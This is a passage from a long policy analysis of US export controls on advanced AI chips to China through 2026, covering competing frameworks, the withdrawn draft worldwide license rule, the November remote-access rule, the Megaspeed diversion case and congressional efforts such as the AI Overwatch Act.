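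AI kept improving rapidly during 2026, so the first part of his argument no longer holds. But he also pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had used only Chinese chips to build a model that codes about as well as American systems. This evidence of how easily China can catch up could weaken the case for controls even if superintelligence is near.

The third question, whether China is racing, is also open. Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI (Chan 2026). If he is right, that would favor a less urgent policy. But Chinese companies may have more ambitious aims than their government, and Sullivan and Feldman expected Beijing to start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence first.

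Forecasts of AI progress influenced the controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes officials who came to believe, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. This belief explains the later tightening better than it explains the October 2022 rule, which came before ChatGPT. MacCarthy cited the historian Chris Miller's view that officials adopted that first rule because they expected advanced chips to drive progress in AI, which they could expect without believing superintelligence was near.

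Companies use the same reasoning. Anthropic, which sells AI models that compete with Chinese ones, expected transformative AI by 2028 and favored tighter controls. Its commercial interest is a reason to examine the evidence for the forecast independently, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

### Market share and dependence

Supporters of sales argue that Nvidia can hold back Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the revenue would also pay for research on the next American chips. It opposed the government's 25% charge because the charge would undermine these goals.

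Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that selling chips to China would reduce the incentive to develop rival chips that could also compete in other markets. Huawei already sells phones and other devices in much of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its data-center chips became nearly as good as American ones, customers there might prefer to buy everything from Huawei.

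The Institute for Progress replied that Chinese chipmakers lack production capacity, not customers. They cannot make enough good processors or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), partly because the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking equipment. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, losing a potential customer to Nvidia does not reduce its output.

Even if American chips displaced Chinese ones, large exports would leave China with more computing power in the short run. In the scenario where the American advantage falls to 4 to 1, exports are almost seven times Chinese production, so China would have far more computing power than it started with even if all its own factories stopped. The argument for sales therefore depends on Chinese chipmakers later falling further behind for lack of revenue and experience.

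Beijing can prevent Nvidia from taking Huawei's customers by subsidizing Chinese companies and requiring buyers to use them. Its limits on H200 imports in 2026 are strong evidence that Nvidia couldn't simply take those customers, though the limits don't show what would happen if Beijing opened the market.

The gap between American and Chinese chips supports parts of the arguments for and against sales. In congressional testimony in 2026, David Feith said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and might be 17 times as powerful by 2027. This gap gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy American chips, which is what supporters of sales want. It also makes selling to them less urgent, because Huawei is further from replacing Nvidia elsewhere. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire concluded that sales were less urgent and wanted the controls to remain.

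In another version of the argument, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American chips. Switching is difficult for developers who write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its processors. But Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators, because the maker can't control what a customer powers with a generator or stop the customer from replacing it. Google moved its main AI training to its own chips, and Anthropic shifted most of its work away from Nvidia, without any government telling them to.

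Using American chips also does little to make people use American AI. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware. An Nvidia chip can run a Chinese model as easily as an American one, while a customer that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software. This difference weakens the comparison White House officials had made between AI and 5G, where Huawei gained a lasting position by selling equipment abroad.

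Both articles recommend renting out computing power instead. A cloud company can check its customers, watch for forbidden uses and cut off access. Renting would also let American companies keep the chips and earn money for as long as customers stay. The articles differ over China. One suggests renting to Chinese companies to preserve American influence, while the other notes that Washington could bar them. Customers who worry about losing access, however, have good reason to prefer owning chips.

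The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a similar dispute inside China. Supporters of buying H200s argue that China's AI industry will be at a serious disadvantage without the best processors. That is close to what American opponents of the sales believe, and it suggests that the immediate benefit to China would be large.

### Chokepoints and the countries that share them

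The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study what they call "weaponized interdependence", the power a country gains by controlling something that others depend on. The United States has used this power through the dollar and advanced technology. *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, describes how other countries now use their own chokepoints against the United States, as China did with rare earths in 2025.

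*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions for a real chokepoint. A country or a group of close allies must dominate the market, buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and cutting off supply must hurt the target much more than the supplier. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, so the first condition holds. The second is less certain because Chinese chips can do some of the same work. The third depends on how much revenue American companies can afford to lose.

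China's rare earths meet all three. China refines about 90% of the world's supply and earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cited an estimate that losing 30% of the supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. The gap between China's export earnings and the potential American loss helps explain why Washington gave up some export restrictions during the 2025 trade talks. Still, Fishman thought China's position would be easier to overcome, because other countries already know how to process rare earths and mainly need time and money. Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, likewise expected semiconductor controls to outlast China's rare earth leverage.

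Whether Washington should use a chokepoint now depends on what it wants to achieve. If it wants to weaken China's military before a possible war over Taiwan, Fishman would cut off advanced chips immediately. If it wants to deter an invasion, he would let China become more dependent on them and threaten to cut it off later. These goals require opposite policies, and the administration had officials who favored each. Deterrence also requires Beijing to believe the threat and remain dependent. Washington's retreat over rare earths made the threat less credible, and China's efforts to make its own chips reduce its dependence.

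Fishman warned against tightening controls gradually, because each step gives the target time to adapt. The chip controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 followed that pattern, and Chinese companies stockpiled chips and machines between rounds. Washington might have achieved more by starting with the later, stricter limits, though officials would have written them knowing less about how companies would respond.

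The theory works differently for chips than for dollars because the United States controls only part of the chip supply chain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and questions whether today's controls are as powerful as their advocates claim.

Buyers and suppliers have different reasons to cooperate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that countries would join a strict control system, even if they disliked it, to keep their access to advanced chips. This argument applies well to a buyer such as the Emirates. But a supplier such as the Netherlands loses sales by cooperating and can gain sales through backfill instead. It needs some confidence that giving up those sales will improve its security and that American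 companies will not take them.

Chip sales to China reduce that confidence. Phillips-Robins saw a difficulty for supporters of sales, because the plan to weaken Chinese chipmakers would work best if allies also restricted more equipment. One candidate was immersion lithography machines, the most capable kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment, some of which China could still buy. The Institute for Progress cited an analyst who doubted that Chinese makers would gain a meaningful share of the market for these machines within ten years. But the Dutch company ASML makes them, so Washington would have to ask the Netherlands to lose more business in China while Nvidia gained some.

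Allied cooperation also reduces what buyers gain by avoiding American companies, if all major suppliers restrict the same equipment. Fishman found a similar benefit in financial sanctions. After the G7 countries froze Russia's reserves together in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose, partly because the euro, pound and yen looked equally risky. This reasoning fails if a capable Chinese supplier exists, and joint restrictions give neutral countries a reason to help create one.

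### Promises that Washington can undo

A data center or chip factory takes years to plan and pay for, so investors need to judge whether an export policy will last. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance each year that Washington will withdraw its permission. The chance that permission survives four years is then only about 41%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

No analyst has established the real probability, and it would vary greatly by country. But the calculation shows why a fairly small annual risk can matter to a long project. A buyer might ask for a lower price, stockpile chips or pay a second supplier in response.

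The record gives buyers reason to worry. Brookings called the H20 decisions "seesawing" in August 2025, and the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the H200 approval that December another "pendulum swing." In January 2026 the administration created a way to license H200s while members of Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the two developments sent mixed signals about American aims.

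This instability weakens the argument that sales would keep China dependent. A Chinese company that expects another ban has reason to develop software for Huawei's chips even while it buys Nvidia's. Just Security noted that Chinese companies were already working on software that could run on both. Washington would have to convince them that supplies would continue before they would stop, but part of the reason for wanting China to be dependent is to be able to cut it off.

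Renting computing power or using an American model can be even riskier than buying chips, because a chip that a customer already owns would keep running if the US government restricted access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a license requirement that the government imposed by letter on foreign access to two Anthropic models. International access to the more widely used model resumed on July 1, 2026, with tighter safeguards. A June 26 letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for the other model.

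Allies that agree to restrict exports have a similar problem. Their companies lose customers immediately, while the security benefit depends on the United States keeping its side of the agreement for years. If the United States partly abandons the joint policy, the allies' own laws can still require them to restrict equipment.

Congress could make promises more reliable by writing them into law. Fishman proposed requiring its approval for some sanctions, including those against treaty allies, because presidents of both parties had repeatedly used economic pressure despite warnings about overuse. A similar law could protect licenses for chip buyers who met agreed conditions, but it would reduce flexibility, including the use of the batch-by-batch approvals that Phillips-Robins suggested.

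How long a policy lasts is also a poor guide to whether it is worth having, because a lasting ban could be ineffective and a short one could delay a rival at an important moment.

### Three policies under five frameworks

The table compares controls shared with allies, deals with single buyers such as the Emirates, and sales to China with few limits.

| Framework | Alliance-based restriction | Bilateral deals | Open sales to China | Assumption behind the disagreement |
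|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Preserves the largest lead if smuggling is low | Preserves the lead if Chinese companies cannot rent the chips | Greatly reduces the lead if China buys millions | How many chips China can make, and how many it would import |
| Timing of powerful AI | Best if superintelligence is near and hard to copy | Best if AI levels off and the contest is over whose systems spread | Easier to defend if AI levels off or China can copy it anyway | Whether a short lead would be decisive |
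| Market share and dependence | Leaves more of the Chinese market to Huawei | Brings new customers to American companies | Best if Nvidia can keep Chinese customers | Whether lost sales would slow Chinese chipmakers |
| Network leverage | Best for weakening China now, since it limits backfill | Adds dependent buyers but gives allies less reason to make sacrifices | Best for a later threat, if China stays dependent | Whether the aim is to weaken China or deter it |
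| Durability | Strongest where allies have their own laws, weaker if Washington relaxes its rules | Depends on licenses and exemptions that BIS can withdraw | Depends on permission from both Washington and Beijing | Whether buyers and allies expect the policy to outlast their investments |

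## 2026: a withdrawn draft and a return to license requirements

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that could have required a license to export AI chips almost anywhere in the world. It withdrew the draft on March 13. In November, BIS issued a narrower rule that requires licenses for five more countries and restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies. The same president and commerce secretary had set aside the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

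### The draft worldwide rule

BIS promised in May 2025 to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The government's agenda of planned regulations described "a more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI abroad, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The White House office that reviews regulations received a draft on February 26, 2026.

Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, saw a document that set out conditions by the size of an installation.

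| Number of chips | Conditions under discussion |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to Washington |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

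*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, says the draft counted chips in units of Nvidia GB300s and would have required the largest buyers to meet both of the last two conditions. Alper and Nellis describe those two conditions as alternatives.

If the unit was a single GB300 processor, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, the bands were large by the standards of the Biden rule:

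1,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 3,800 H100s

200,000 × 60,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760,000 H100s

Under the Biden rule, a buyer in the second tier could get about 1,700 H100s without a license, and its country had a basic cap of about 50,000. The draft had no reported national cap, so a rich government willing to give assurances and invest in the United States could have obtained far more chips than Biden's officials had planned to allow.

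Close allies would have been worse off than under the Biden rule, because the draft had no equivalent of that rule's exception for buyers in 18 allied countries and territories. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Britain was one of the 18. Under the draft, the project could have needed a promise from the British government, inspections by American officials and perhaps British investment in the United States.

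Biden's plan and the Trump draft both started from a worldwide license requirement, set looser rules for small orders and used access to chips to get commitments from foreign governments. Biden's officials mainly wanted commitments on security, and the Trump draft added financial ones. Commerce said in a post on X that it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The draft would have made bilateral commercial deals the normal way to buy chips in bulk, rather than an exception, but it did not cover model weights.

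Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help stop diversion and make the largest AI data centers more secure. But he thought requiring licenses worldwide was too broad for that purpose, and suspected the administration wanted leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his suspicion, because a foreign investment in a Texas data center does not prevent chips in Europe from being smuggled.

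News of the draft broke on March 5, and Nvidia's shares fell 1.7% that day. Eight days later the review office's website listed the rule as withdrawn, with no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official told Freifeld of Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with security.

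In another sign of disagreement, a White House official had already told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, according to Fudan University. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to objections from the American AI industry. The two accounts are compatible, since the officials who wanted to export more were the industry's natural allies.

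### The American AI Exports Program

Three days after the withdrawal, Commerce opened a new phase of an export promotion program that Trump had ordered in July 2025. The Department of Commerce (2026) invited groups of companies to offer "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI: computer hardware, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries.

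A "pre-set" consortium covers all five layers and has a standing offer to buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that each pre-set consortium needs a lead company, called the anchor member, and that a company can belong to several consortia. Foreign companies may join unless they are in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or are owned or controlled by someone there.

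The Secretary of Commerce chooses the packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the White House science office. American officials then present the packages to foreign buyers. Members still need export licenses wherever the regulations require them, but they can get priority in license reviews, which matters more when applications pile up, as they did in 2025. They can also get preferential access to federal credit programs and diplomatic help.

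The International Trade Administration (2026), the part of Commerce that runs the program, received 78 applications by July. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times the agency's internal estimate, and that officials worried Commerce and State had too few staff for the work. In November Commerce chose the first 33 packages. Applications for specific export deals were due to open on November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). The program's name now uses "SI" instead of "AI" because Trump ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence".

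These figures measure sellers' interest but do not show whether the program has led to additional sales, which was the main worry of Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They wanted the administration to use the program as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. One of the groups chosen in November includes Salesforce, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Salesforce already sells business software around the world, so its selection does not show whether the program is producing new sales.

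The program is a commercial policy that starts with American sellers and offers many countries similar packages. The Gulf agreements started with one buyer and a promise to invest, but under this program a foreign buyer can choose a package without investing in the United States.

### Pax Silica and the meetings with Xi

The State Department has its own effort, Pax Silica, which brings together allies in the AI supply chain. In August 2026 the department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). By July it had also helped sign more than 28 agreements on critical minerals, which IANS links to reducing dependence on Chinese supplies. Those agreements could eventually weaken the rare earth leverage China used in 2025.

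Pax Silica involves allies, but it differs from the alliance-based control on chipmaking equipment, under which the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict what their companies sold to China. The August program makes it easier for partners to trade with one another, and a country can join without giving up Chinese customers. The two approaches could complement each other, since allies that gain business from the United States may find it easier to accept losses in China.

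Trump and Xi Jinping met in May and September 2026, but neither meeting is known to have produced an agreement on AI chips. At the end of May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' offices abroad needed licenses for advanced chips, which was not a concession to Beijing. The September trade talks, however, extended the suspension of the rule on listed companies' subsidiaries. Good relations with Beijing may also have affected how quickly Washington acted against a company in Singapore.

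### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International rents computing power to Chinese companies from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. Renting out computing power and diverting chips are legally separate matters. BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted chips in Malaysia without a license, but sending the same chips to it in Shanghai required one.

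Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in the second week of November 2026, after scrutiny of his relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed. She reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is unclear how many of the chips reached China.

The affair put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at odds with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump added that he understood "both sides of it".

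Commerce and the Justice Department responded with a joint account of the case. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents visited Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

This shows that Commerce had not ignored the case, but it only partly answers Bessent. ABC News's account includes no license requirement for sales to Megaspeed and no Entity List designation. Nvidia stopped selling by its own choice, which could not stop other suppliers from doing so. BIS could have imposed a license requirement on Nvidia at once with an "is informed" letter, as it had done with the makers of chip design software. If Trump's suggestion about Lutnick is right, the truce with China delayed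 enforcement even though no one had formally conceded anything.

### Licenses for five countries

On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of what BIS calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

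Buyers are exempt from the requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. To use the exemption, they must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Biden rule had also favored American cloud companies, by routing most foreign purchases through a few of them.

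Commerce also warned that it could restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require more licenses or downgrade those countries' status under US export rules. It could also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. The rule is a unilateral restriction. Countries that help enforce it can avoid these penalties but gain no new access to chips.

### Renting chips to Chinese companies

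Another part of the rule applies worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to an overseas data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. In H200s that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The threshold is only 200 of the newer GB300 processors. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, so the threshold is enough for ordinary business use and small experiments but not for training a leading model.

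An operator cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing a customer's work between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that data centers count together if a network lets them share work as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Singapore. Each site is below the threshold, but if the two are linked, the total is above it:

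900 × 15,800 ≈ 14.2 million

BIS attached the control to the chips and how they are used, rather than simply declaring that renting out computing power is an export. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, that change of use can itself require a license, even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. The control can therefore apply to a chip for as long as it works. According to Tom's Hardware, people were already questioning in August whether Commerce had the authority for such a rule. A bill that has passed the House would state that authority explicitly.

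BIS will decide these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on shipping chips. A Chinese company that wants to own H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but one that wants to rent them there may get a decision on the merits. The difference makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a company that rents its chips but not one that owns them.

Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and the operator reports it. A company such as ByteDance could still rent a large number of chips to choose what its users see. It would be hard to verify that nobody used the same chips to train a language model, so the exemption depends heavily on the operator's records.

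Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which will matter most to operators that plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster also found that BIS had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, which could expose operators that had relied on the old advice about cloud computing.

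### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS promised to do so. It eliminated the worldwide license requirement, the controls on model weights and several license exceptions, and restored the older requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the Biden administration's rule: a license exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Trump administration relies heavily on the second part to enforce its new controls, because most of the chips going to Malaysia or Singapore are made in Taiwan.

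BIS also tightened the January 2025 checks on chip factories. If a chip's designer is in a country that faces a license requirement, the factory now has fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. This should restore some of the effectiveness the checks may have lost when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. A front company in one of the five countries would find it harder to order chips for Huawei, though one in a country with no license requirement might still be able to.

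| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Draft, February 2026 | Rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License requirement | Worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies | Worldwide, with allies included | Older country groups and five named countries |
| Limit on quantity | National caps for most countries | No cap reported, but stricter conditions for larger orders | No national cap |
| Role of the buyer's government | Could double its cap through an agreement | Assurances, and possibly investment | Penalties if it tolerates evasion |
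| Rented computing power | Limits on some buyers' rentals | No specific limit reported | License above 12 million TPP for Chinese and certain other customers |
| Model weights | License for the most advanced closed models | Not covered | Control removed |

The new rule is much narrower than either predecessor for most of the world. Poland, for example, no longer faces even a theoretical cap. But the rule is stricter on remote access than the Biden rule, which had only partly closed that gap.

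### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule, unusually for an agency press release, as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

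The statement is hard to take entirely literally. The rule lists two BIS officials as contacts for general and technical questions, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported a few days before the release that Commerce was finishing the rule. The statement is better evidence of who had taken control of the policy. Treasury does not normally review chip licenses, and its secretary had just publicly criticized Commerce. Treasury may have used the wording to claim credit, or Commerce may have used it to disown the result, but the press release doesn't indicate which.

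### Why the rule came in November

Much of the rule's content predates the scandal. In 2023, BIS asked the public for ideas on remote access. In May 2026, it confirmed that Chinese companies needed licenses for chips at their foreign offices (Quartz, 2026), which left renting chips remotely as an obvious alternative. By August 28, according to Tom's Hardware, officials were considering a rule on remote access through Thailand and Singapore and might show it to trade groups in September.

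Diversion cases had been accumulating too. In July, Taiwan detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents in a China smuggling case. Such cases help explain why BIS added license requirements for whole countries, since a control on renting chips does not stop smuggling. They do not explain why it acted in mid-November, because officials had known about Megaspeed for two years.

The Megaspeed affair best explains the rule's timing. BIS released the rule within days of Huang's resignation, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The Information noted that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. The affair also explains the statement about Treasury and the National Security Council, which would be hard to understand without the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick.

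The congressional elections of November 3 had less to do with the rule, since officials were already working on it more than two months earlier and the new Congress would not meet until January. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight as part of the background, so the results may have given the administration another reason not to wait. No one has produced evidence that the results changed the rule's terms.

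Trump left for Asia the day the rule was released, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. If the administration had cared most about the truce, it would probably have held the rule until he returned. It may have released the rule then to have something to bargain with at the meeting, but pressure at home is the simpler explanation.

### Reactions

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day without naming any, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. Beijing had answered the December 2024 controls more quickly and concretely, with a ban on mineral exports. By November 2026 that ban was suspended as part of the truce, so reviving it would have put the truce at risk.

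The law firm Morrison Foerster said that the rule would have "major implications for a broad set of industries" and that some of its changes were a surprise. It advised companies to consider challenging the 12 million threshold and the method of counting linked data centers. It also suggested that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, about a month before existing data centers must have their licenses.

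Singapore was the most directly involved of the five countries. Its government had confirmed the week before that it was investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia. All five countries now have reason to police such shipments more closely, because Washington has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. They also have reason to resent the rule, because their own cloud companies must apply for licenses for chips that American competitors can install nearby without one.

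## After the November 2026 elections: Congress and the next handover

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of November 3, 2026, and take control in January 2027. Donald Trump stays in office until January 20, 2029, and BIS, which still answers to him, can keep granting licenses and issuing rules without asking Congress. The new majorities can investigate those decisions, delay appointments and funding, and try to write export controls into law.

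Republicans still control the outgoing Congress, and on December 8 a senior House Republican released the final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. It would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, make companies track their chips, and push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on that text. The House could vote within days, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and Trump's signature.

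### What the new majorities can do

The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees and decides what they investigate. According to *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026), Gregory Meeks and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees, already lead their party's inquiries into Nvidia. Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. All three would normally become chairs if Democrats won their chambers.

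Committee chairs can issue subpoenas. Companies usually comply eventually, but an administration official may refuse, and the committee must then sue or ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute. Subpoenas could still reveal facts the administration has not published, such as how much the Emirates have invested in American data centers or why BIS promised favorable reviews to the investment firm MGX, though publishing those facts would not cancel any license.

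The Senate confirms the commerce secretary and the head of BIS. If either job became vacant, Democrats could demand commitments from the nominee, as Republicans tried to do with Gina Raimondo in 2021. They lack this leverage over officials already in office, and an acting official can sign important orders, as one did in the ZTE case.

Congress has more leverage through spending. It could fund more BIS inspectors, or forbid BIS to spend anything on licensing particular chips. Such a ban would be part of a larger spending bill, and if Trump vetoed that bill, he would risk closing the agencies it funds. But spending bans usually last a year, and 41 senators can block a spending bill by refusing to end debate.

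The same 60-vote requirement applies to most other laws, so Democrats will need Republican votes before they face a veto. They have often had Republican votes on chips. Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsors the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate with Warren as his main partner. Two more senators from each party joined them at the start, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. The change of majority will probably affect who runs the inquiries more than how many members want tighter controls.

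### The inquiries so far

Republican chairs opened the main inquiries after reports about Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. In November, the chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang for a closed-door interview. John Moolenaar, one of the three, said they would subpoena him if he did not agree to a date. The chairs also asked to interview Nvidia's general counsel, and the Foreign Affairs chairman called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to a hearing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify on December 10.

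Huang, whom Nvidia has since rehired, testified in early December and denied sharing sensitive information. Senators questioned him closely about whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The parties are asking somewhat different questions. Moolenaar wants to know how Chinese intelligence may have influenced Huang and, through him, American policy. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, asked whether anyone told officials not to investigate because of Huang's relationship with Trump. Democratic chairs will probably turn the inquiries from Nvidia toward the administration, though Republicans had already called both Lutnick and Kessler.

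### Why a veto protects a license

An early House version of the AI Overwatch Act would have given Congress the final say over exports of powerful chips to adversaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. A House committee advanced it in January 2026, just after BIS opened the way for H200 sales. But the president could veto a resolution blocking a license, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by its own vote alone.

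Suppose BIS wants to license 50,000 H200s for Alibaba, and both houses pass a resolution against it. Trump would probably veto the resolution, since his own administration proposed the sale. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A party with 230 representatives and 52 senators (numbers chosen only for illustration) would need these votes from the other side:

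290 − 230 = 60 representatives

67 − 52 = 15 senators

Members of Congress who oppose exports gain much more from a ban written into law than from a right to object. A president who wants to allow sales of a banned chip must persuade both houses to change the law, and 41 senators can block the change.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require BIS to send two committees the application, the proposed license and its reasons, then wait 30 days before issuing the license. The wait would be 60 days for papers sent between July 10 and September 7, around Congress's summer break. Members could use the time to hold a hearing or press the White House, but the bill has no procedure for voting down a license, so BIS could issue it even if all of them objected.

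### What the AI Overwatch Act would ban

The April bill divides data-center chips into two groups. For China and other "countries of concern," BIS would have to deny every license application for the more powerful group. It could license the weaker group, but only case by case.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance (TPP) | Treatment for China in the April bill |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | License possible after notice to Congress |
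| H200 | About 15,800 | License possible after notice to Congress |
| B30A, reportedly planned for China | About 30,000 | Banned |
| B300 | About 60,000 | Banned |

The H20 needs a license because the bill covers chips that can move 1,400 gigabytes per second or more to and from memory, and the H20 moves about 4,000.

The main threshold for the ban is a TPP of 21,000, the same figure BIS used in January 2026. A second test bans chips with a performance density of 21 or more. The H200, on about 814 square millimeters of silicon, narrowly escapes:

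15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

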